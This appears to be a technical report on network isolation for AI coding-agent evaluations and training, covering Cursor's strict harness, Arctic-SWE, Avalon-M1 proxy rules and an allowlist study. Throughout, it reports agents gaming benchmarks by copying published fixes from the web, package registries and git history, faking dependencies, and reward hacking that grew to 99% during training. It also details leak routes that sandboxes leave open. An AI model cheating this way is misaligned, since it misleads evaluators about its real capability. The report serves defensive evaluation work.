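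GPT 5.5 did best, with 25% of its top answers correct. The open-weight models had negative Brier skill scores in their usual harnesses, so they would have done better not to answer. In a separate test, GPT 5.5 reached 31% with all the news up to the day before each outcome. Web access after the event could raise accuracy from 25% towards 100% without any improvement in forecasting, because Goel and colleagues kept only questions that models could answer in April 2026 with full web search. They removed the others because the recorded answers might be wrong.

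A date filter on a live search service did not keep out later information. In one trial, an agent on the simulated date of 30 January searched Brave for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, asking for results from January only. Brave returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that already named the medallists in the race, which was held on 8 February. Pages can change after the date a search engine records for them, and later events can also affect the order of the results.

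That single leak would affect one question in 330, changing accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. The larger problem is that an evaluator would not know how many other answers the agent had found the same way. A run includes from 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls, and someone would have to check the searches among them for leaked results. With a fixed collection and no web access, the evaluator can check the collection once, before any agent runs.

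### What an API-only policy costs

Without downloads, the evaluator has to put every package and document the agent may need into the sandbox's image, the stored file system from which each sandbox starts. If the earlier repair task ran under Anthropic's rule and Beautiful Soup was missing from the image, `pip install beautifulsoup4` would fail at the DNS lookup. The agent could perhaps write a substitute with Python's built-in HTML parser, but it would probably fail a task that depends on a large compiled library. The agent is also limited to the libraries the evaluator anticipated, even if a programmer would normally choose another, so its score depends partly on how well the evaluator prepared the image.

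METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that, at the strict level, the platform refuses to start a task that requests internet access if the evaluator has allowed none. If the evaluator has only left a host off the list of allowed hosts, there is no such error. Connections to that host fail during the test, which can look like a failure by the model. METR advises operators to launch one small run first.

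A missing package can also make an agent more likely to misbehave. Anthropic tells evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it and may go outside the permitted scope. Evaluators can check this by running a known solution in the finished image with the network off, though other reasonable solutions may still fail if they need packages the image lacks.

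FutureSim shows how much missing documents can reduce a model's accuracy. GPT 5.5's accuracy on the last day was 24.8% with daily news updates, but 17.9% when Goel and colleagues gave it only articles from before the simulation. Even the updated collection lacked social media posts. On the Nepal question, GPT 5.5's forecasts followed the prediction market Polymarket with a slight lag, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the model's less current sources. The local search tool also needs a data-centre GPU to run its embedding model, although this costs little compared with running the closed models.

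The same preparation makes a test easier to repeat. Every model gets identical packages and documents, and an evaluator can rerun the test months later without wondering whether a website has changed. Goel and colleagues could vary one condition at a time, such as the arrival of news, because everything else stayed fixed.

How well an API-only policy works depends on the task. It suits many hacking exercises because the evaluator can supply both the tools and the target machines. It often suits repairs to existing software too, since the project's dependencies are known. It works less well when the agent has to design a new program or reproduce research, because choosing and installing libraries is part of the work. METR says that most tasks run unchanged at its strict level, but evaluators can still permit named hosts at that level, so the claim does not show how many tasks would run with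 no named hosts permitted.

METR also lets an evaluator allow access to package hosts, or the whole internet, for one task while the other tasks stay offline. In a cybersecurity evaluation under Anthropic's rule, even PyPI would be a second outside connection, so the evaluator would need to agree on an exception with Anthropic.

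## Cursor and Arctic-SWE: coding scores with only package downloads allowed

The answers to the most widely used coding benchmarks are on the public web, as FutureSim's were. An evaluator who wants agents to install packages during such a test has to give them network access without letting them fetch those answers. Two groups tried this in 2026 by allowing package downloads and blocking almost everything else. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in June how far scores fell under such a policy. In October, a team led by the data company Snowflake described similar sandboxes for Arctic-SWE, a system for training coding agents.

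Both groups tested agents on SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained software projects. Each task is based on a published change to a project, such as a bug fix, and the sandbox holds the code as it stood just before that change. The agent receives a description of the change and has to write it, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded.

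### Evidence before 2026

CAISI ran into this problem on SWE-bench Verified, which it had been running with open internet access so that agents could install the packages a task needed. It searched its transcripts with an AI model and found that in 2 of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 had read a newer version of the code it was meant to repair. CAISI found no other model that solved a task this way, but warned that the search could have missed cases.

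CAISI's *Background* collects earlier reports from others. METR had seen models change the tests or find existing answers. Users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents reading about later changes in a project's git history, the record of its saved versions. Scale AI, a data company, had found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, and blocking that site lowered their performance by about 15%.

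According to Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), the 15% drop applies only to the roughly 3% of questions for which agents found the dataset with its answers. A whole benchmark's score would change by less than half a percentage point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, later measured score inflation of up to 4% across six public benchmarks.

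### Cursor's audit

Cursor found far more copying. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company had an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history in the sandbox. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

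Some agents worked out from the sandbox that a fix existed. One task, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, used a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution. In another case, an agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and the correct answer.

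### Scores in the strict harness

Cursor then reran the benchmarks in what it calls a strict harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the git history with a new one that contains only the current version of the code, and it restores the original history for scoring. It also blocks all network access by default, except that a proxy lets the agent download dependencies from a list of package registries. Cursor describes the proxy as a best-effort control. Even the strict scores may include some copying, because a registry may offer a later release of the library under repair that already contains the fix.

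On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor does not consider the model's ordinary score on this benchmark reliable. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Cursor also published results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In this selection, the words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

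| Model | Ordinary harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |

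The choice of harness changes how models compare. Opus 4.8 (max) led Opus 4.6 (max) by 14.8 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one. Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.5 (xhigh) in the ordinary harness but fell behind it in the strict one.

Scores fell in all 18 rows of Cursor's full table. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern, but it could explain much of any single small drop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The drops of 1 to 4 points for individual GPT models are within that range, but the drops of 14.1 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro are well above it.

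### How much of the drop was copying

The amount of copying is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated, because an agent that copies a fix might have been able to write it. If the audited runs are the ones that scored 87.1%, about 640 of them passed, and about 400 of those used a retrieved fix. The strict harness reduced the number of passes by only about 100, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those 400 tasks without copying.

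Dan and colleagues found similar figures while repairing SWE-bench Pro. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). It may have failed some of the other 114 by chance, since a model does not solve exactly the same tasks on every run.

The same reasoning may explain two conflicting results for Opus 4.6. The startup Datacurve reviewed a sample of runs on SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 had taken the fix from the git history in more than 12% of its runs, and those runs made up about a quarter of its passes. Yet it lost less than one point in Cursor's strict harness, perhaps because it could solve nearly all of those tasks without copying the fix. However, Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model, and Opus 4.6 may have copied less in Cursor's runs. In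 Datacurve's sample, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never read the fix from the history.

Cursor changed the history and the network together, so its scores do not show how much each contributed. The audit suggests that the network mattered more for Opus 4.8, which found the fix on the web about six times as often as in the history. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for games, offers a more direct comparison. It ran five combinations of model and settings on tasks drawn from public code, with the network open and again with it sealed. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than with it sealed.

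Part of the drop could also come from losing legitimate help, such as a library's documentation or an image linked from the bug report. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval in its tests. It concedes that agents may lose some of a bug's context, but judges the risk of leaked answers to be the greater problem.

The available evidence suggests that honest work on these benchmarks needs little web access. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents could use the web freely on SWE-bench but did so in less than 1% of their tool calls, and a manual check found no cheating. Dan and colleagues let their agents reach only the model endpoint, not even a package registry, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks. This result does not show how much Opus 4.8 lost, because Opus 5 is a newer model and Dan and colleagues had repaired or discarded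 many faulty tasks. The models may also remember some fixes from training, which no network rule can prevent.

Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* gives Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro as 69.2%. That is lower than both of Cursor's scores and much closer to the strict one. The two companies' setups may differ in other ways, but Cursor's result is no reason to subtract 14 points from another evaluator's published score.

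### Why the rate of copying varies

The prompt affects how often agents look for a published fix. Cursor saw more attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a different prompt change at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Poolside added a sentence to the task telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from other versions of the project. In early tests with a version of its model that was especially prone to copying, the sentence reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

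Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models copy far more often than older ones. The Opus results in Cursor's table fit this conclusion, but later evidence is mixed. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs (about 5%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 downloaded the task's own project. The figure for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's audit was 57%. Unclear task descriptions may have encouraged some of the earlier searches, and Dan and colleagues had since rewritten many of those descriptions.

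Models from other developers can copy just as often. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all traffic at the network layer except to the model endpoint. Copying rates vary so much that an evaluator can't take a low rate in someone else's study as evidence that an open network is safe.

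### Arctic-SWE's sandboxes

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains small open-weight models to repair software. It uses the same isolation for training and testing, and this isolation resembles Cursor's. It removes the later git history from each sandbox during setup. The network policy blocks direct outbound traffic and leaves two connections: a tunnel to the training system, through which the harness inside the sandbox reaches the model, and a package proxy that requires authentication and serves only the sandboxes.

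Liu and colleagues call the proxy settings, which the model can see and delete, "connectivity, not containment". As in METR's design, the network layer has to block every route except the proxy.

The policy also blocks the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a rented machine information about itself and sometimes credentials. When a sandbox starts, a small program tries to connect to three of the service's known addresses. If any of them responds, the system abandons the run. This check catches a sandbox that started without its network policy, but it would miss a faulty policy that blocked these three addresses and left GitHub open. An evaluator who copies the idea should therefore also test whether the sandbox can reach a public website.

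Liu and colleagues tested what the isolation prevents by running Qwen3.8-27B through 60 SWE-bench Pro trials with the network and history open, and 60 with both closed.

| | Open | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Trials passed | 39 (65.0%) | 30 (50.0%) |
| Trials with cheating | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fix in the git history | 17 | 0 |
| Fetched source code over the network | 7 | 0 |

The counts for the two routes add up to more than 19 because some trials used both. Qwen mainly used the history, whereas Opus 4.8 had mainly used the web, so closing only one route would have affected the two models very differently. The 15-point difference in the pass rate is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way if the trials are independent. The audit is stronger evidence, because it found cheating in almost half of the successful open trials and in none of the isolated ones.

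The isolated agents may have had less access than the general policy permits. In their evaluation settings, Liu and colleagues list outbound traffic as blocked while the agent works. A package proxy is available only during grading, and only for SWE-bench Pro.

### When training rewards the leak

Leaks matter more in training because the model can learn to exploit them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely, including copying the fix if that passes the tests.

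Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the git history left in place. In their test of finished models, a Qwen model of that size had cheated much less often than the 27-billion-parameter one. At update 10, about 5% of the trained model's attempts included a command that looked past the current version of the code. By update 200, 99% did. This raised the average reward by 0.30, on a scale where a failed task normally earns 0 and a solved one earns 1. A low rate of cheating at the start of training is therefore little protection against cheating later.

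Poolside noticed a similar leak by accident. Over one weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20%, to about 64%, high enough to top the public leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way, so Adams and colleagues suspected a fault and found that the model had been taking solutions from the git history.

Network rules can't close this route because the history is already inside the sandbox. An ordinary copy of a project includes every version up to the day it was copied, and resetting the files to an earlier version does not delete the later ones. Liu and colleagues delete all the labels that point to later versions, then the versions themselves. The clean-up can fail without stopping the run, and in one case they discovered only after 240 updates that it was missing. They now check directly that no labels or links to outside copies remain.

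An evaluator who discovers a leak can close it and rerun the test, but a developer who discovers one in training has to retrain the model, because the habit of copying is now in its weights. Liu and colleagues measured the growth of this habit only for copying from the git history, but models trained with open network access are rewarded for copying in the same way.

### How much access a coding test needs

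CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, reports that agents in its tests used the internet most often to install packages, which an evaluator can often do in advance. For cybersecurity evaluations, CAISI planned to allow package installation and a list of approved websites, because agents also had legitimate uses for documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI was trying to prevent cheating without understating what a model can do. Anthropic's later rule doesn't permit access to the documentation or the database.

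Running tasks offline can make some of them impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose own tests contact outside websites, for example to check links or post a file. Agents had solved all nine with network access, but offline the tests timed out whatever the agent submitted. Liu and colleagues removed these tasks and eight with other defects, leaving 483 of the original 500.

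Dan and colleagues instead changed the network rules between stages. Their sandbox has internet access during setup, can reach only the model endpoint while the agent works, and has internet access again during grading, because 32 tasks need downloads then. This also avoids a problem Poolside had when it tried blocking GitHub, which the software that prepared and graded the tasks still needed. The agent's code runs with internet access during grading, but by then the agent can no longer change it.

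Blocking packages can also lead agents to cheat by faking dependencies. Dan and colleagues found that when agents could not download a dependency, they sometimes made a fake one outside the code they were supposed to submit. With the fake in place, the tests passed in the agent's own sandbox. Dan and colleagues caught these fakes by copying only the submitted changes into a fresh sandbox and grading there. A package proxy would remove one reason for faking dependencies, but grading in a fresh sandbox is useful under any network policy.

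CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts as well as restricting the network. Its AI reviewers initially flagged too much, such as every internet search, so people checked the results and refined the criteria. The reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Combining several models' verdicts reduced the effect of any one model's occasional errors. For benchmarks where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests making the check part of the scoring, so that runs that break the rules fail automatically.

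The task prompt should state the same rules that the reviewers apply. CAISI's original instructions for Cybench did not tell models that looking up solutions was forbidden. Its original instructions for CVE-Bench, a set of tasks on known software vulnerabilities, banned any additional information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. The revised prompt allows the source code but forbids published analyses of the vulnerability.

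Evaluators also need to publish their network policy, since scores from open and closed sandboxes are not comparable. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified did not clearly specify a network setting, so CAISI learned that other evaluators were running it offline only after reading their transcripts.

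## Avalon-M1: registries that hold the answer

Cursor's strict harness blocked the web but left package registries open, and a registry may hold a later release of the library the agent is repairing. General Reasoning, the company behind Avalon-M1, ran into this problem while training the model's teams of agents. In an appendix on the 147 training environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring, Zarov and colleagues describe the leaks they found and the network rules they wrote in response.

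Two of the training collections matter most here. *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduced OpenSWE, which has 45,320 environments from over 12,800 Python repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, built much like SWE-bench's.

These are training environments, but an agent can find the published change in the same places during an evaluation. The rate of copying doesn't carry over directly, because training makes any rewarded behavior more common. Training also exposes leaks more thoroughly than most evaluations do. Each round of Zarov and colleagues' audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, and many kinds of fault first showed up in the agents' behavior rather than in code review.

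### After the history was removed

OpenSWE's sandboxes originally contained each project's full git history, including the fix. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories so that agents could not reach anything in them later than the task's starting version. In one audit after this change, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions that earned the full reward of 1.0 did so through network downloads.

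By these figures, the 24 sessions earned about 87% of all the reward in the OpenSWE audit. But those sessions may have involved easier tasks. Training attempts each task 16 times, so 66 sessions could come from as few as five tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 24 would have succeeded without GitHub.

To find such cases, the auditors extracted every tool result and error from each session and searched them for signs of copying, such as downloads from code-hosting sites and git commands that reached past the starting version. They also rebuilt the submitted work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. An evaluator can run the same searches on transcripts, but a search for code-hosting sites would miss a fix downloaded from a registry, because the command looks like an ordinary installation. Zarov and colleagues give no figure for how often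 agents used a registry this way.

Network rules block only some of the ways an agent can get the answer. Zarov and colleagues fixed 14 environments in which agents could recover a solution from files, git history, the original repository or a registry. They also fixed 60 that returned part of the reference answer in feedback or error messages.

### Why a registry can supply the fix

When a project's maintainers fix a bug, they usually publish a new release, and the registry keeps it alongside the old ones. An agent that can reach the registry can download the new release and copy the corrected file. The download is often readable source code. *An Empirical Analysis of the Python Package Index (PyPI)* (2019) relied on this when it collected the source archives of the packages on PyPI.

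Some benchmarks take their answers directly from a registry. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on upgrading a package from one release to the next, using releases from PyPI or GitHub, so a public site already holds each finished upgrade. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists package archives, issue trackers and web pages among the places where coding agents look up fixes.

*VulnBump* (2026), an evaluation from the security company Snyk, shows how the same gap can remain. Agents must replace vulnerable dependencies in 43 real projects without breaking the projects. Snyk removed the git history and blocked GitHub and several sites that mirror its files, but left the registries open because agents need them to install the safer versions. About 25 of the projects are published libraries, and their later releases may show which versions the maintainers chose and how they adapted the code.

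Snyk did not keep the transcripts of Claude Code, one of the agents it tested, so nobody can check whether Claude Code used those releases. Any such leak would probably have favoured Claude Code over Snyk's own agent, which had no web tool and was told not to fetch such material. Snyk's agent still came first, with 90.2% of upgrades passing against 77.5% for the better Claude Code setup. A leak therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, but it could have inflated Claude Code's score.

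### How Avalon's egress proxy works

Zarov and colleagues turned off network access where they could. Other tasks needed packages or pre-trained models, so they extended their egress proxy to apply a separate policy to each sandbox.

A policy is an ordered list of rules that allow or deny a request according to its host, path and HTTP method. Presets, which are ready-made sets of rules for common registries, follow these rules, and a final rule denies everything else. The presets cover PyPI, Ubuntu packages, npm (the JavaScript registry), Go modules, Rust packages and tools, and the servers that deliver Hugging Face files. This order lets an operator make exceptions to a preset. If the first matching rule decides, a specific denial has to come before the preset that would otherwise allow the request.

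Avalon's proxy, like METR's, looks inside the encrypted TLS tunnel and checks each request's method and path. Docker's proxy can match both of these and the query parameters at the end of an address. NVIDIA's OpenShell also checks which program in the sandbox is making the connection. That check would add little in Avalon's sandboxes, where agents have administrator access and can replace almost any program.

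When the proxy denies a request, it immediately returns HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", with the reason. If it silently dropped the request, the installer might wait a long time, which matters because Avalon's agents work against a deadline. The message also helps transcript readers distinguish a blocked download from a mistake by the model.

In audit mode, the proxy logs the requests a policy would deny but lets them through. An evaluator could run a known solution in this mode to find out which downloads it needs, then correct the policy before enforcing it. Scored runs need the enforcing mode.

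Avalon's rules can also change between stages, like those of Codex's cloud service. The environment starts with a setup policy, under which scripts clone repositories and install dependencies, and switches to the agent's policy before the agent's first command. The switching function returns only after the new policy is in effect and the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old one, including tunnels still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a connection that a setup script had opened to GitHub could remain usable after the rules changed.

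Some environments also need wider access during grading. A program that the agent left running could use that access too, unless the evaluator stops it first or grades in a fresh sandbox.

The rules are in the proxy and in a network policy in Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, so an agent can't change them from inside the sandbox.

### A rule list for a Go task

About a fifth of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 are in Go, whose registry exposes more than most. A Go package, or module, is usually named after the address of its source repository, such as `github.com/example/parser`. By default, the `go` command downloads modules from a mirror run by Google, `proxy.golang.org`. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) explains that the mirror supplies its stored copy even after the original account has disappeared. Code from GitHub can therefore still be downloaded through the mirror when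 GitHub itself is blocked.

The mirror also serves commits that aren't part of an official release. When a user requests a commit, the `go` command converts the request into a pseudo-version. *Empirical Analysis of Vulnerabilities Life Cycle in Golang Ecosystem* (2024) gives the example `v0.0.0-20191109021931-daa7c04131f5`, made up of a base version, the commit time and a commit identifier. The commit must belong to one of the repository's branches, according to Go's documentation source, *content/static/doc*. A merged fix meets that condition at once, so an agent can download it even if the maintainers have never published another release.

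A fork is another person's copy of a repository, often with the same version labels under a different owner's name. Zarov and colleagues therefore deny every module path of the task's repository and its forks, and put those rules before the Go preset.

For a task in the imaginary project `github.com/example/parser`, the policy could look like this, where `*` stands for any text, including slashes:

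```
1  deny    any method  proxy.golang.org  /github.com/example/parser/*
2  deny    any method  proxy.golang.org  /go.example.org/parser/*
3  deny    any method  proxy.golang.org  /github.com/fork-owner/parser/*
4  preset  go-modules  (allows GET requests to proxy.golang.org)
5  deny    everything else
```

Rule 2 exists because a project can also publish its module under its own web address. The paths in the table below follow the layout in *Life of a Go module*, a guide to how Go downloads code.

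| Path requested from `proxy.golang.org` | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/github.com/other/yaml/@v/v1.2.0.zip` | Allowed | The preset matches. This is an ordinary dependency. |
| `/github.com/example/parser/@v/list` | Denied | Rule 1 matches. The reply would list the project's releases. |
| `/github.com/example/parser/@v/main.info` | Denied | Rule 1 matches. The reply would identify the newest commit on the main branch. |
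| `/github.com/example/parser/v2/@v/v2.0.1.zip` | Denied | Rule 1 matches. Go adds `/v2` to the path from a module's second major version. |
| `/github.com/fork-owner/parser/@v/v1.4.0.zip` | Denied | Rule 3 matches. |
| `/github.com/unlisted-owner/parser/@v/v1.4.0.zip` | Allowed | No denial names this fork, so the preset applies. |

If the preset came first, the proxy would allow all six requests. The last row shows that the list is weak even in the right order, because a popular project can have thousands of forks and anyone can create another after the evaluator has written the rules.

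The proxy's status code also matters for Go. By default, according to Go's documentation, the `go` command tries Google's mirror first, then connects directly to the source repository if the mirror reports the module as missing. It stops if the reply is 403. Rule 5 of this policy would block the direct connection anyway.

Rule 1 can also block a module the agent needs, because large repositories often contain several modules and a dependency may require an older version of one of them. The evaluator can download that version under the setup policy, before the denials take effect.

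### The same policy for Python

PyPI holds only the releases that someone has uploaded, so an unreleased fix is not there. Most benchmark tasks are old enough, however, for the maintainers to have published a release since the fix. For an imaginary package called `example-parser`, the rules would be:

```
1  deny    any method  pypi.org                /simple/example-parser/*
2  deny    any method  pypi.org                /pypi/example-parser/*
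3  deny    any method  files.pythonhosted.org  /packages/*/example_parser-*
4  deny    any method  files.pythonhosted.org  /packages/*/example-parser-*
5  preset  pypi
6  deny    everything else
```

Python packages require more kinds of rules because PyPI keeps the list of releases and the files on different hosts. Rule 1 blocks the page that pip reads, and rule 2 blocks a machine-readable page of the same package's details. Rules 3 and 4 block the files, whose names may contain an underscore or a hyphen. The evaluator also has to look up the package's PyPI name, which can differ from the repository's name and the name that programs import.

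A fork on PyPI must have its own name, so the rules would not block it unless the evaluator added that name. They would also not block copies hosted elsewhere. Ubuntu distributes many Python libraries as system packages, so a policy that combines the PyPI and Ubuntu presets needs denials for both.

Denying a package can stop the agent from installing others. Before pip builds a package from source, it normally downloads the build tools into a temporary environment. If the task is to repair setuptools, the most common of these tools, denying it would make many of those builds fail, so the evaluator would have to supply an old copy inside the sandbox.

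The exceptions needed depend on the kind of task. In Avalon's machine-learning environments, agents may use PyPI and download models, but the policy blocks Hugging Face datasets, presumably because a public dataset can contain the test answers.

### Three ways to keep the fix out

Besides blocking the task's own package, an evaluator can limit the registry to releases from before the task's date, or preinstall every dependency and turn the network off. The table compares the three options, assuming that GitHub and the rest of the web are blocked in each.

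| Where the fix is | Task's own package denied | Registry limited by date | Everything preinstalled, network off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later release under the project's name | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A later release of a fork | Available unless listed | Blocked | Blocked |
| A later release of another package that includes a copy of the code | Available | Blocked | Blocked |
| A second permitted registry | Available unless listed | Available unless also limited | Blocked |
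| A release from before the cut-off date | Blocked | Available | Blocked |
| The sandbox's own files | Available | Available | Available |

A date limit doesn't require knowing every name the fix might appear under. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can adapt old code to newer libraries, uses pypi-timemachine, a tool that sits between pip and PyPI and returns package information filtered by date, in the format pip expects. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (2023) built a similar proxy for JavaScript that filters npm's replies to remove versions published after a chosen time.

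Both works used the filter to reconstruct past installations, not to contain an agent, so an evaluator has to close some gaps. The npm proxy reads the date from the requested URL, so an agent could request a later date unless the egress rules allow only the URL with the correct one. Filtering the list of releases also doesn't remove the files, so an agent that can still reach `files.pythonhosted.org` can download a later release from its full URL. A package proxy that serves the filtered list and the permitted files would close this gap.

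The cut-off can be wrong for the task. Maintainers sometimes fix a bug in one release series before they fix it in another, so an earlier release may already contain the answer. A strict date can also block legitimate work. In *VulnBump*, the safe version of a dependency may be newer than the project that uses it, so the evaluator would have to block the project's own later releases but apply no cut-off to its dependencies. In SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues work out the installation steps from each repository's latest task and reuse them for the earlier ones. The packages installed for an older task may therefore be newer than the task, and pip might find no compatible versions from before the cut-off.

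Avalon's rules can't apply a date limit by themselves, since they allow or deny requests and do not edit replies. For Go, a more specialised filter could read the date in a pseudo-version. An ordinary release number such as `v1.4.0` contains no date, so the filter would have to look up when each release appeared.

Preinstalling everything blocks the most routes to the answer. The build instructions in *PROBE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents find bugs, require a complete list of exact package versions, including the dependencies of dependencies, and require the project's history to be replaced with a single commit. In a test where agents write whole projects, *The Verification Horizon* goes further and disables the network so that neither `pip install` nor `git clone` works.

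Preparing the images takes work. For SWE-rebench V2, an AI agent tried once to install each of 21,692 repositories and succeeded with around 20%. The finished images occupy 26.36 TiB, or about 0.9 GB per task. An evaluation with a few hundred tasks needs far less storage, but each image still has to work without downloads. Badertdinov and colleagues designed theirs to do so. Avalon's agents still fetched fixes in SWE-rebench V2 because the network was available, so preinstalling packages helps only if the evaluator then cuts off access.

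An offline image can still contain an answer. In one Avalon environment, agents had to write a Markdown parser in Go from scratch, but one team copied a Markdown library from the installed Go tools and renamed it. Zarov and colleagues responded to such cases by checking the source and the build.

If a task can't run offline because the agent has to choose its own libraries, the evaluator can combine the other two remedies by using a date-limited package proxy that also blocks the project's own package. This leaves fewer gaps than either remedy alone.

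## Permission Denied: a list of 205 allowed domains

Writing separate rules for each task's repository, as Zarov and colleagues did for Avalon-M1, takes a lot of work. An operator can instead use one ready-made allowlist of common developer sites for every task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a list hinders coding agents when combined with other common corporate restrictions.

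"Permission Denied" calls its evaluation "policy-graded" because the restrictions come in grades, not because it scores agents on whether they respect the policy. An agent passes if its finished work passes the task's tests, even if it spent most of its time looking for ways around a block. The experiment measures how the restrictions affect performance, not how well they contain an agent.

### The experiment

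The team, from Accomplish AI, tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build and the remaining four in a harness called Terminus-2. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 9,612 trials.

In the open condition, the agent has administrator rights and full internet access. The non-root condition removes only the administrator rights. The strictest condition also makes most of the file system read-only, blocks the remaining ways to gain privileges and limits the network to the allowlist. Nobody tells the agent about these limits, so error messages are its only sign of them.

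The harness and the egress proxy both run inside the sandbox. The proxy answers requests for unlisted domains with status 403, and a firewall rule rejects any connection from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy. Private addresses and the cloud metadata service are always blocked. The proxy checks the IP address that each listed domain resolves to, so the agent can't use a listed domain to reach them.

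The proxy runs under the administrator account, which the agent cannot use. That is enough for measuring performance, but an evaluator who wants containment should put the proxy outside the sandbox, as METR does.

Before each trial, probes check that blocked connections fail, even through simple bypasses such as another port or a numeric address, and that permitted connections succeed. If a required probe fails, the system discards the sandbox and starts a new one. These probes would catch the kind of faulty policy that Arctic-SWE's three-address check could miss.

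### How much the network layer cost

To find tasks that the strictest condition made impossible, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solutions and, where one no longer worked, tried to write another that obeyed the policy. They failed for seven tasks. Six require writing to a part of the file system that the policy protects, and one requires a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the allowlist.

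The table gives success rates on the other 82 tasks for a selection of the models.

| Model | Open (%) | Non-root (%) | Strictest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5 | 61.0 | 57.3 |
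| All 12 models | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop. The last step, which adds the allowlist together with the file and privilege limits, accounts for the other 1.8 points. Four of the 12 models scored higher after that step, so chance may explain part of this small difference.

However, the order of the steps probably hides some of the allowlist's effect. Of the 82 tasks, 32 needed a new solution. The allowlist alone broke 6 of the official solutions, the file and privilege limits alone broke 15, and the two together broke 11. If an agent already fails one of those 11 tasks because it lacks administrator rights, adding the allowlist changes nothing. A fourth condition that restricted only the network would have measured the allowlist's effect directly.

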